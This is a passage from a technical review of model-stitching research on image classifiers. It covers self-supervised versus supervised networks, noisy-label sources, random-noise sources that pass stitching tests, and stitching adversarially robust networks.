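where r̄(x) is the source's averaged activations, W is the stitch layer's 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, and C is the target's frozen classifier, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. If the rows of C are linearly independent, the product CW can be any matrix of that size. The stitch layer can then turn the target's classifier into any linear classifier at all, and the experiment becomes a linear probe of the source.

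SwAV and DINO should therefore do well at this cut whether or not their representations resemble the supervised network's. SimCLR should have a penalty of about 5 to 7 points because its linear accuracy is that much lower. That penalty is slightly above the upper limit in the table, so the table may cover only earlier cuts.

Bansal and colleagues point out that their result agrees with *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), which found that the two kinds of network make similar errors and show a similar reliance on texture over shape. This agreement is only weak support, because the 2020 paper concerns the networks' outputs and not their internals.

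### SimCLR and supervised training on CIFAR-10

In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched a SimCLR ResNet-18 and a supervised ResNet-18 together in both directions. The largest penalty was 3 points, in the same range as for two supervised networks with different starting weights, a baseline that the ImageNet experiment lacks. CKA similarity varied more, from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and was lower than between two supervised networks.

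They explain the disagreement by saying that the two representations differ "only superficially", in directions that don't matter for the classification. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose both networks have the same k coordinates that the classifier uses, each with variance a, and each network also has m coordinates of its own with variance b that the classifier ignores. If all the coordinates are uncorrelated, the CKA formula reduces to

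$$\text{CKA}=\frac{k\,a^2}{k\,a^2+m\,b^2}$$

Suppose two networks each have as many private coordinates as shared ones, and the private coordinates have 1.36 times the variance of the shared ones. Their CKA is then 0.35, even though the networks agree on everything relevant to the task.

This account is plausible, but the low penalty doesn't prove it. The stitch layer may instead lead the target to the right answers in a different way, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested for other ResNets. A direct test would be to remove the supposedly irrelevant directions from both networks and see whether either loses accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues don't report one. The directions could also matter for a task other than sorting images into these ten categories.

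In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained three SimCLR and three supervised ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and used CKA to compare them layer by layer. The outputs of the residual blocks were similar through most of the network but diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks.

SimCLR's activations for two differently altered copies of the same test images became more alike with depth, especially in those last layers. The supervised network did not learn this invariance, and its final activations moved sharply towards the class structure. Even so, linear probes classified the images more accurately with depth in both networks. SimCLR had therefore learned class information as a by-product of its own task.

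This mostly supports the stitching result, with a measure that doesn't depend on a trained stitch layer. However, Grigg and colleagues found that the activations inside the residual blocks, before each block adds its input back, were dissimilar beyond the first few layers. Bansal and colleagues stitched only between blocks and saw no reason to expect different results within them, but the low CKA values inside the blocks may be one.

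The difference in invariances also affects how to interpret the 3-point penalty. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue that ordinary stitching doesn't account for what each network ignores. They construct inputs that the source represents almost identically to real training images, train the stitch layer on these inputs to copy the intact target's behaviour, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the target responds to something the source ignores, its outputs on the constructed inputs will be misleading and the stitch layer will learn the wrong map. SimCLR and supervised networks might look less interchangeable under this test than under ordinary stitching.

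### Sources trained on poorer labels

If networks trained without labels still develop compatible layers, bad labels should also do limited harm. Bansal and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 images with less informative labels. One source learned only to tell animals from objects. The appendix leaves birds out of both groups, presumably by oversight. For three other sources, they replaced 10, 50 or 100 percent of the labels with random ones. A random label has a one in ten chance of being correct, so about 91, 55 and 10 percent of the labels were still correct.

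Each source was stitched into a network trained on the normal labels. The first half of the source's layers was as good as the target's own, except when the source was trained on fully random labels. In the later layers, label quality made a difference.

The source trained on two classes is a much weaker network than the target. Even if it never confused an animal with an object, it could only guess within each group and would get 20 percent of the ten-category labels right. Its early layers still fit. A low penalty in the first half of a network therefore doesn't show that one training objective is better than another, or even that the source is good at the task. The same applies to SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, because much cruder training might have produced early layers that fit equally well. Ranking objectives requires comparing later layers, preferably before the last cut, because stitching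 there becomes a linear probe.

The failure with fully random labels shows that training on 50,000 photographs makes early layers compatible only if the training signal is somehow connected to what is in the photographs. A network can fit random labels only by memorising each image's label, whereas the self-supervised methods have to find something that different views of an image have in common.

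In the experiment on the number of training images, a source trained on 5,000 correctly labelled images fell behind in the middle layers, whereas here a source trained on the full set with half the labels randomised kept up through the first half of the layers. Perhaps the early and middle layers depend more on having many images than on having correct labels. The experiments used different targets, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

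Mehta and Bonner (2026) found a similar result in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 2 to 64 broad classes, then compared the activations with recordings from the visual cortex of humans and macaques. In the higher visual areas, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the recordings at least as well as networks trained on the usual 1,000.

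Two further results parallel the stitching experiments. The match with early visual areas changed little with training, and in the macaques' first cortical area an untrained network matched best. When Mehta and Bonner sorted images into classes by raw pixel statistics such as brightness and contrast, rather than by content, networks trained on those classes matched the higher areas less well than an untrained one.

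However, coarse labels did change the representation. Mehta and Bonner used an existing network's activations to define four classes and trained a new network on them. At the first fully connected layer, which comes late in this architecture, the classes overlapped in the old network but were separate in the new one. This fits the finding that labels matter more in later layers, though resemblance to a brain differs from compatibility with another network.

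### Newer comparisons of the final layers

Recent work suggests that the exact form of the objective matters more than whether it uses labels. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) compares ordinary contrastive learning with three supervised alternatives. The first is almost the same as SimCLR's loss but uses labels to avoid pushing apart images of the same class, the second pulls all images of a class together, and the third is standard cross-entropy.

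After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the contrastive network had a CKA of 0.87 with the network trained on the first of these losses, but only 0.043 with the one trained to pull classes together. The network trained with cross-entropy fell in between. So a self-supervised network can be very similar to one supervised network and almost unrelated to another, at least by CKA.

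The similarity to the first loss makes sense because, with C equally common classes, only about 1 in C of the other images shares a given image's class, so leaving those images out changes the loss less as C grows. Luthra and colleagues prove a bound along these lines and found that the networks' similarity increased with the number of classes. They concede that the bound is largely uninformative beyond the first few epochs of large-scale training. They also gave the networks the same starting weights, batches and image alterations, which should make them more alike than independently trained networks. When they trained the networks for much longer, the similarity declined.

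The low CKA with the class-pulling loss is compatible with the stitching result, because it applies to the end of the network, where Grigg and colleagues had already found divergence, and a stitch layer could still compensate for the difference. However, the low CKA makes it harder to speak of a single supervised representation. Bansal and colleagues used only a standard supervised network as the target, so their result may not hold for a target trained with a different supervised loss.

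Across a broader set of networks, high accuracy does not guarantee similar final representations either. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had low CKA. On single-domain datasets, such as those of flowers, accurate networks tended to have similar representations. The claim that good networks converge on one representation therefore depends on the images used to compare them.

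*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports convergence more strongly. It compared a supervised vision transformer with DINOv2, a later self-supervised network, by testing how well individual coordinates could pick out broad groups such as cats or vehicles. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single coordinate exceeded 0.70 for 11 of 12 groups in the supervised network and for 9 of 12 in DINOv2. Supervision evidently sharpens a class structure that self-supervised training also produces. However, the two networks did not learn from the same data, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

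### Parity, not improvement

None of these stitching experiments shows a better objective improving a weaker network. On ImageNet, the self-supervised sources were about as accurate as the supervised target, except for SimCLR, which was clearly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues report small penalties in both directions and no gains. The results support the "all roads lead to Rome" prediction, at least for most of the network's depth, but they don't test whether "more is better" extends to better objectives.

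Testing this would require a source whose objective gives it a real advantage. SwAV's early layers could go into a SimCLR target, for example. The SwAV paper gives the following accuracies for ResNet-50s on ImageNet:

| Training | Linear classifier on frozen layers, all labels | Whole network trained on 1% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5% (trained end to end) | 25.4% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 53.9% |
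| SimCLR | 70.0% | 48.3% |

SwAV is 5.3 points ahead of SimCLR with the same architecture. A penalty at the middle cuts that is negative and lower than a self-stitch control's would show that SimCLR's later layers can use SwAV's better features. Otherwise, the result would suggest that SwAV's advantage comes from features those layers can't use.

A second experiment could stitch early layers from the self-supervised networks into the supervised one when labels are scarce. The last column of the table shows that the self-supervised networks are far stronger in that setting, so their early layers might improve the supervised network considerably. But the self-supervised networks also learned from all the unlabelled images, while the supervised network saw only 1 percent of the collection, so a gain could be due to the extra images as much as to the training objective.

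Which network is stronger can also depend on the task. On ImageNet, SwAV is slightly behind supervised training, but its features did better on every transfer task its developers tried. On those tasks, SwAV would be the stronger source and the supervised network the weaker target. Mai and colleagues come closer to testing this with large pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which differ in both training data and objective.

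## Unrelated networks and noise that also pass the test

Bansal and colleagues tried an untrained network as the source, which should fail if stitching measures shared representations. Later researchers tried other sources that should fail, including networks that had learned something different from the target and even random numbers generated without a network, and many of these passed.

### Untrained sources

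The untrained network tested whether the stitch layer was doing the learning itself. It passed the stitching test only at the earliest cuts, and CKA followed the same trend. Hernandez and colleagues ran a similar check on CIFAR-10 with small ResNets. When either half of the stitched network was untrained, accuracy was low at nearly every cut. In the exceptions, the untrained half was only a few layers long.

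These results rule out a stitch layer that can learn the whole task, but not one that can exploit any well-organised set of activations. Random layers probably fail at late cuts because they scramble the images without grouping them by class. A trained classifier does group them by class, whatever features it uses.

The check also depends on how hard the images are to classify. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained linear probes on untrained ResNet-18s. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the probes were 98 percent accurate near the input and 83 percent just before the final classifier. On patches of plain colour, they were 100 percent accurate at every depth.

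The same paper reports a case where random layers beat trained ones. The target was a VGG19, a convolutional network without skip connections, trained to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. An untrained source did worse on such images the deeper the cut, but when each digit had its own background colour, it did better than the target's own early layers did in a self-stitch.

### Networks that rely on different cues

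Networks often learn shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues asked whether stitching can detect that two networks rely on different cues. They made four versions of MNIST:

| Version | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on a background colour specific to that digit | Digit |
| Digit | Digit on a randomly chosen background colour | Digit |
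| Colour | Digit on a randomly chosen background colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour without a digit | Colour |

A network trained on Digit can't use colour to find the label, and one trained on Colour-Only has never seen a shape. Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on each version and used the Digit network as the target. They trained and tested the stitch layers on Correlated images, where either cue is enough. All the sources raised the target's accuracy at all five cuts. These are the accuracies for the first cut, including the results with the source and target swapped:

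| Network | Intact | As source, with Digit as target | As target, with Digit as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

In the last row, Colour-Only layers raise the Digit network from 97.8 to 99.9 percent, and Digit layers raise the Colour-Only network from 68.6 to 98.5 percent. If a gain meant that the added layers were better, each network's layers would have to be better than the other's. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching can't rank representations.

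This conclusion depends on comparing each stitched network with the intact target. The Digit network stitched to itself already reaches 99.5 percent, so 1.7 of the 2.1 points gained with the Colour-Only source don't require a second network, and that source is only 0.4 points ahead of the self-stitch. The stitch layer was trained on images where colour reveals the label, so it can presumably pass on colour information that the intact Digit network had learned to ignore. One would also need to stitch the Colour-Only target to itself to tell whether any contradiction remains.

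Even with the self-stitch control, a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks share features. A source that learned only about colour works as well in a shape-recognising target as a source trained on the Correlated images. Some shape information may leak through the colour network, because the images contained digits when Smith and colleagues trained the stitch layer.

They therefore removed the digits, training and testing the stitch layers on plain colours. The sources were Colour-Only networks, and the targets had been trained on greyscale MNIST. Accuracy was 100 percent at every cut, compared with the targets' 99 percent on their own digits. However, an untrained source also reached 100 percent, as did a greyscale network stitched to itself. The task is so easy that the result reveals little about the source, but it does show that layers trained to recognise handwritten digits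 can be reused to classify colours.

Restricting the stitch layer further didn't help. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the stitch layer between a colour network and a digit network. With a mild penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent or higher. Stronger penalties made stitching fail at some cuts, but they also made it fail when the colour network was stitched to itself.

Smith and colleagues estimated the rank of the activations after the first target layer following the stitch. The rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At some cuts, it differed clearly between sources that were equally successful, so the target was evidently processing different activations to reach the same answers.

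### Noise, birdsong and shifted labels

Smith and colleagues also ran the test without a source network. For each class, they drew one random vector the same size as the target network's input at the cut, which is 3,136 numbers at one cut in their ResNet-18. They made 6,000 training copies and 1,000 test copies of each vector and added a little random noise to every copy. They then trained the stitch layer to connect these noisy copies to the Digit network, which classified them at least as accurately as it classified images.

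They repeated this with 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and tried pairs of networks trained on different data. In each case they trained the stitch layer on the source's data. The table gives the accuracy for cuts before each block and before the final linear layer. The baseline is the target's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized target, whose baseline is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

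| Source and target | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

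The noise result is the most damaging, because noise passes the test in the middle of the network, where a low penalty would normally be the best evidence of similarity. One can even choose the penalty by changing the spread of the clusters. For an MNIST target with 98 percent accuracy, narrow clusters gave an accuracy of 99.7 percent and the widest gave 96.0 percent.

The birdsong result is less impressive than it sounds. The target had learned to tell ten bird species apart from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, and the source supplied activations for photographs from ten ImageNet categories. The stitched network beats the baseline only at the last cut, where stitching amounts to a linear probe, so success shows only that an ImageNet network's final activations separate ten ImageNet categories. Smith and colleagues did choose a demanding baseline. The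 intact birdsong network scores 6.6 percent on the photographs, and the stitched network beats that score at every cut.

The test with the Stylized network is the most similar to the experiments with stronger sources. This network was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the category, so it has to rely on shape. Standard ImageNet networks lean towards texture. The standard network is about 16 points more accurate on ordinary photographs, and stitching its early layers into the Stylized network improves accuracy from the third cut onwards, by 14 points at the last cut. Stitching in the other direction carries a large accuracy penalty at every cut. "More is better" predicts this same pattern, but here it appears between two networks known to favour different cues.

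That comparison has limits. Both networks learned the same 1,000 categories from versions of the same photographs, so they may share a great deal despite their different biases. The stitch layer was also trained on different images in each direction, so one direction isn't an exact reversal of the other.

In the cleanest demonstration, Smith and colleagues cut a single greyscale MNIST network, stitched it to itself, and trained the stitch layer with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The network's activations for a 7 and an 8 must differ, or it couldn't tell them apart. Accuracy still matched the intact network's at the later cuts, but fell at the early ones. Shifting the labels by other amounts gave similar curves in a short test on one network.

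### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues' explanation is that the source's activations already form a separate cluster for each class. A linear map can then move each cluster to a place where the target gives the desired answer.

For class c, let μ with the subscript c be the centre of the source's cluster, and let t with the same subscript be any activation that the target labels as c. Put the centres side by side as the columns of a matrix M, and the chosen activations as the columns of T. If the centres are linearly independent, one suitable map is

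$$W=T\,(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W\mu_c=t_c\ \text{ for every class } c$$

An activation that lies a small distance ε from its centre ends up at

$$W(\mu_c+\varepsilon)=t_c+W\varepsilon$$

and the target labels it correctly as long as Wε is small enough. It makes no difference whether the clusters stand for digits, colours or random vectors. Nor does it matter which cluster goes with which label, so the shifted labels work too.

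A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than this, because it applies the same small matrix at every position and can't move information between positions. The target's remaining layers have to make up for that. This may be why the 1,000 noise clusters failed at the first two cuts, where a ResNet-50 has the fewest channels. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have been enough at those cuts. With only two clusters, accuracy reached 100 percent after one epoch.

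They also take the lower accuracy with wider clusters as support for their explanation, since wider clusters are harder to separate. That is probably only part of the reason for the drop. With about two thousand numbers per activation, an unrestricted linear classifier should easily separate even the widest clusters, so the drop probably comes more from the limits of the 1×1 convolution and the frozen target than from the clusters.

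Balogh and Jelasity (2023) had already discussed clustering as an explanation for successful stitching. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, they stitched ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to ones trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes, but the images have little in common.

Balogh and Jelasity found that the outcome depended on which images they used to train the stitch layer. When they used the source's images, the stitched network kept the source's accuracy if the cut was in the last layers. This worked better when the source was adversarially trained. The stitched network kept the target's accuracy when they trained the stitch layer on the target's images and cut in the first layers. They argue that early layers do general preprocessing, while the last layers mainly turn ten clusters into ten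 answers, which is the same task in both networks. Two-dimensional plots of the activations show the classes becoming more separated from the fourth block to the eighth.

Csiszárik and colleagues had tried something similar with an ImageNet source and a target trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained the stitch layer on the portraits. The stitched network had 99.8 percent of the target's accuracy at the earliest cut they report and 97.0 percent at the latest. Always giving the more common answer would already achieve 87.6 percent, so the loss at the latest cut is about a quarter of the target's advantage over that strategy. This suggests that the ImageNet features had become a much poorer substitute by that point.

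### Late layers in early positions

If clusters are enough to pass the test, a source's late layers should fit almost anywhere in a target, even at much earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues had already observed this. They trained all 16 ResNets that have one or two residual blocks in each of four stages, and stitched every block of every network into every block of every other. Where the feature maps differed in spatial size, the stitch layer resized them.

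They expected each source layer to fit only one or two target layers at a similar depth. What they found was high accuracy, near 90 percent, whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the target layer in proportion to its network's length. For block i in a source of length I and block j in a target of length J, the condition is

$$\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}$$

The pattern also held between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34.

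Hernandez and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that the networks may either preserve most of an image's detail throughout or discard it until only the class remains, in which case the stitch layer need only pass on the class. The second, mentioned earlier, is that the stitch layer "hacks" the target by giving it activations unlike its own.

Their tests of the hacking hypothesis were inconclusive. They compared the target's own activations with those produced by task-loss training and by feature matching. Task-loss training usually produced activations further from the target's, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted. They also stitched later layers into the very first layer, so that the stitch layer produced an image. Images from deeper source layers had less detail, but the images showed no other clear pattern.

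Clustering makes both explanations plausible, since a stitch can pass on the class and still produce unusual activations. Clustering may also explain why stronger sources raise accuracy. Suppose a network trained on 25,000 images separates the classes as well by its fifth block as a network trained on 10,000 images does by its sixth. Its fifth block would then act like a deeper layer, and the weaker network's remaining layers would receive classes that were already better separated. Accuracy would rise even if the two networks used different features to form their clusters.

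### Task-loss training against feature matching

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity made a more thorough test of the hacking hypothesis. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights. For each block, they looked for the most similar block in the same network, which ought to be the block itself, and in another network, where it ought to be the one at the same depth. The table shows how often each method found the right block:

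| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Feature matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Feature matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3 percent for the twelve transformer blocks. None of the methods does well between transformers, but only task-loss training fails to match a block to itself, even though it started from the feature-matching solution, which passes.

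The figures may overstate the failure. Most networks stitched by task-loss training had excellent accuracy, so tiny differences could decide which block ranked first. The test shows that task-loss training barely distinguishes between blocks, not necessarily that it gives the wrong blocks much higher similarity scores than the right ones.

The researchers then tested whether the stitch layers produce normal activations. For each target layer, they trained a detector to tell the target's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. A score of 0.5 means the stitched activations look like the target's own on CIFAR-10, and a score of 1 means the detector can separate the two perfectly. With task-loss training, many scores were close to 1, even where the stitched network was highly accurate. The exceptions were mostly early layers stitched to themselves or to their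 counterparts. With feature matching, high accuracy coincided with normal activations.

This is stronger evidence for hacking than Hernandez and colleagues had, but it comes from small image classifiers, and the paper acknowledges that larger models and other kinds of data might behave differently. The paper also says that task-loss training is still suitable for showing that two networks lack functional similarity. If a stitch layer fails despite being free to produce unusual activations, the two networks are probably incompatible, provided the training worked.

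Csiszárik and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in 2021. When they started the stitch layer from the least-squares solution and trained it on the task loss, performance improved but the match to the target's activations got worse. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch layer to lower the CKA while keeping accuracy. The CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas the average for stitched pairs of different ResNets was 0.92. A target can evidently give the same answers for quite different activations.

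Their CelebA experiment suggests that feature matching also reveals a change of task more clearly than task-loss training does. At one of the later cuts, task-loss training reached 99.9 percent of the target's accuracy with a CelebA source and 98.4 percent with an ImageNet source. With feature matching, the figures were 98.8 and 93.5 percent, a gap more than three times as large.

But feature matching can underestimate compatibility, because it fits all the variation in the target's activations, including large variation that has little effect on the answer. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitch layer to a rank of 4, 8 or 16, task-loss training did better than least squares, so the directions with the most variance weren't always the most useful. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't reach high accuracy with feature matching, even when they trained for 30 epochs instead of four. A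 bad result from feature matching is therefore only weak evidence against similarity, although a good result is strong evidence for it.

### What a successful stitch still shows

One defence of stitching is that it tests whether a network can use a representation, whatever its features mean. Bansal and colleagues see it as an advantage that the stitch layer can ignore features that don't matter for the task. Balogh and Jelasity argue that similarity is undefined until one specifies which function must be preserved. By this standard, the colour and shape networks are interchangeable on Correlated images, where either cue identifies the label.

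Smith and colleagues use "similarity" differently, to mean that two networks capture the same information from their input. Their results don't count against a claim about usability, but they do count against inferring shared information from usability, as Bansal and colleagues do when they describe stitchable networks as having "essentially equivalent internal representations".

The experiments with noise, birdsong and plain colours also depart from the original method, because they measure the stitched network on a task the target never learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they needed the change to rule out leaks. In the experiments on data, training time and width, all the networks learned the same categories from CIFAR-10 images. This leaves less room for the networks to rely on unrelated cues, but they still can, since an animal's fur and its outline can each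 indicate its class.

Some sources do fail the test. The Stylized network's layers fail when stitched into the ImageNet network, noise fails at early cuts, and on CIFAR-10 untrained layers fail at late cuts. Smith and colleagues reply that one could learn as much from a network's accuracy or from a direct measure of clustering. That is fair for the last layers, but in the middle of a network the classes may not be well clustered yet, and stitching measures how well the target's remaining layers can use the representation. Smith and colleagues describe the stitch layer and target as "a complex but fixed probe". Such a probe can still rank sources by how useful they are to that target.

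### Controls for a stronger source

An experiment with a stronger source therefore also needs a self-stitch and a source that is as strong as the target but trained separately. With these, and with the same training images for every stitch layer, the total gain over the intact target splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(A)-\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{\text{strong}};A)=\;&\big[\mathcal{L}(A)-\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_A;A)\big]\\&+\big[\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_A;A)-\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{\text{equal}};A)\big]\\&+\big[\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{\text{equal}};A)-\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{\text{strong}};A)\big]\end{aligned}$$

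The first bracket is what the stitch layer adds within the target alone. The second is the effect of switching to another network as strong as the target, and is usually negative. Only the third is due to the source being stronger. Using several sources as strong as the target is better than using one, because the penalty for switching networks can vary between training runs.

Even a large third part wouldn't show that the two networks use the same features, since better-separated clusters could produce it. Feature matching helps here, although it probably won't reproduce the gain. If a stitch layer fitted by feature matching brings the penalty close to zero, the stronger source contains most of what the target's own early layers supply. If only a stitch layer trained on task loss works, and a detector flags its outputs as abnormal, the gain may come from activations that the target never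 produces by itself.

The remaining control is to test the stitched network on images that separate cues which usually occur together. The Colour-Only source and Digit target reach 99.9 percent on Correlated images, but they would probably do badly on digits with random backgrounds, because the stitch layer learned to rely on colour. For photographs, one could change the textures and leave the shapes intact. If a source trained on 25,000 images helps a weaker target on ordinary photographs but not on the altered ones, its advantage depends on texture. Bansal and colleagues measured their gains on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, which can't separate texture from shape because they come from the same collection as the training images.

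## Adversarially robust and standard networks

The digit and colour networks relied on different cues because Smith and colleagues designed their images that way. Ordinary photographs can lead to a similar difference. A standard network and a robust one, which is trained to withstand attacks, can learn from the same labelled images and still seem to use different features. It is also hard to say which is stronger, because the standard network usually does better on unaltered images and the robust one does far better on images an attacker has changed.

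### Training against attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training uses such images as training material. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

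θ is the network's weights, x is an image with label y, and δ is an alteration from the permitted set Δ. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average. Ordinary training is the special case in which Δ contains only δ = 0.

No formula gives the worst alteration, so the attack must search for it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves them back if they leave the permitted range, and repeats. Balogh and Jelasity, whose 2023 paper is the main stitching study of robust networks, let each colour value in CIFAR-10 move by up to 8/255 of its full range. When they train robust networks themselves, the attack takes ten steps of 2/255.

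Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the permitted range, because a weak attack misses alterations that a better one would find. Balogh and Jelasity used a fast variant of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. The full version lowers the scores of their two main robust networks by only about one more point. Their main experiments use four ResNet-18s:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
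|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Standard | 90.67% | 0% |
| N2 | Standard | 93.66% | 0% |
| R1 | Robust | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| R2 | Robust | 80.24% | 52.07% |

N1's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered test images, is 6 points higher than R1's, but R1 is almost 57 points more accurate under attack. R1 is a stronger source for R2 because it is more accurate than R2 on both measures.

### Why robust layers might not fit

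Engstrom and colleagues showed how differently the two kinds of network represent images. They trained standard and robust ResNet-50s on ImageNet and on a reduced version of it, and took the activations just before the final classifier as the representation R. Then they picked two unrelated images and altered the first until its representation matched that of the second:

$$x_1'=x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

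With a standard network, the altered image still looked like the first image even though its representation nearly matched that of the second, whereas with a robust network it came to look like the second. Researchers call this procedure inversion because it recovers an image from its representation.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the starting image could change. A small change was enough to match the standard network's representation, but matching the robust network's took a change much larger than any it had been trained to withstand. Inversion of robust networks worked even for photographs from categories absent from training, so the effect doesn't depend on the network having been trained on the image's category.

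Balogh and Jelasity mention two more reasons to expect a difference. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest that robust networks generalise from a different set of features, and Bai and colleagues (2021) found that robust networks cluster their representations differently. If a standard network's later layers depend on fragile patterns that adversarial training suppresses, then a robust source network should provide few of the patterns they need.

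### Stitching for clean accuracy

Balogh and Jelasity cut the networks after each of the eight residual blocks and joined them with a 1×1 convolution. In the first set of experiments, they trained the convolution with the task loss on unaltered images, and they repeated each experiment three times.

Clean accuracy stayed between that of the two intact networks at every cut, whether the source was robust and the target standard or the other way round. When R1 supplied the early layers and R2 the later ones, the stitched network could be more accurate than either intact network. The standard network's later layers can evidently classify ordinary photographs without whatever features the robust network lacks.

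Robust accuracy fell much more. With a standard source, it disappeared after the first few cuts. With a robust source and a standard target, it survived only when the cut was in the last layers. More surprisingly, cuts in the first half destroyed robustness even when both networks were robust.

### A robust network stitched to itself

The self-stitch control explains why stitching two robust networks together reduces robustness. Balogh and Jelasity inserted a stitch layer into R1 and R2 separately and trained it for clean accuracy. At almost every cut, the network became more accurate on unaltered images and less robust. The results looked much like those for R1 and R2 stitched together. Incompatible features can't be the reason, since a network's features are compatible with themselves.

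The stitch layer is small for such an effect. Including biases, it has 4,160 trainable parameters after the first block and 262,656 after the last, in a network with about 11 million weights. A plausible explanation is that a robust network still carries information that helps on ordinary photographs but that an attacker could exploit. Its later layers would give that information little weight, and the stitch layer would amplify it.

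Balogh and Jelasity froze the weights of both networks but let the batch normalisation layers update their running means and variances, so more than the stitch layer changed. If a robust network's statistics come partly from attacked images, replacing them with statistics from clean images could itself favour clean accuracy. This is probably a minor factor, because freezing the statistics made practically no difference to performance in preliminary tests of ordinary stitching. They don't say whether those tests included a robust network stitched to itself.

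The self-stitching control matters for any claim that stronger early layers improve a weaker network. N1 is the stronger network on clean images, and stitching its early layers into R1 raises R1's clean accuracy, roughly as "more is better" predicts. But R1 also improves when its own early layers are stitched back in, so only the difference between the two gains could be evidence for N1's layers. Balogh and Jelasity plot both curves but give no numerical values. They warn that if a stitched network beats both of its parents, the stitch layer may be too powerful or the parents may not have been optimal. In the self-stitch case, they favour the second explanation.

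### Stitching for robust accuracy

A stitch layer trained on unaltered images has no reason to preserve robustness. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained it adversarially as well. Writing h for the whole stitched network, which consists of the source's early layers, the stitch layer s and the target's later layers, they minimise

$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{task}}\big(h(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell_{\text{task}}\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

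The mixing weight α sets how much attacked images count in training. Training uses the ordinary task loss at α = 0, only attacked images at α = 1, and an equal weighting of clean and attacked images at α = 0.5. The attack always targets the complete stitched network. Training and testing a stitch layer this way took about three hours, compared with half an hour for an ordinary one.

| Source | Target | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
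|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Both accuracies preserved | Practically the same |
| Standard | Standard | Fails | No robustness, but clean accuracy returns at later cuts |
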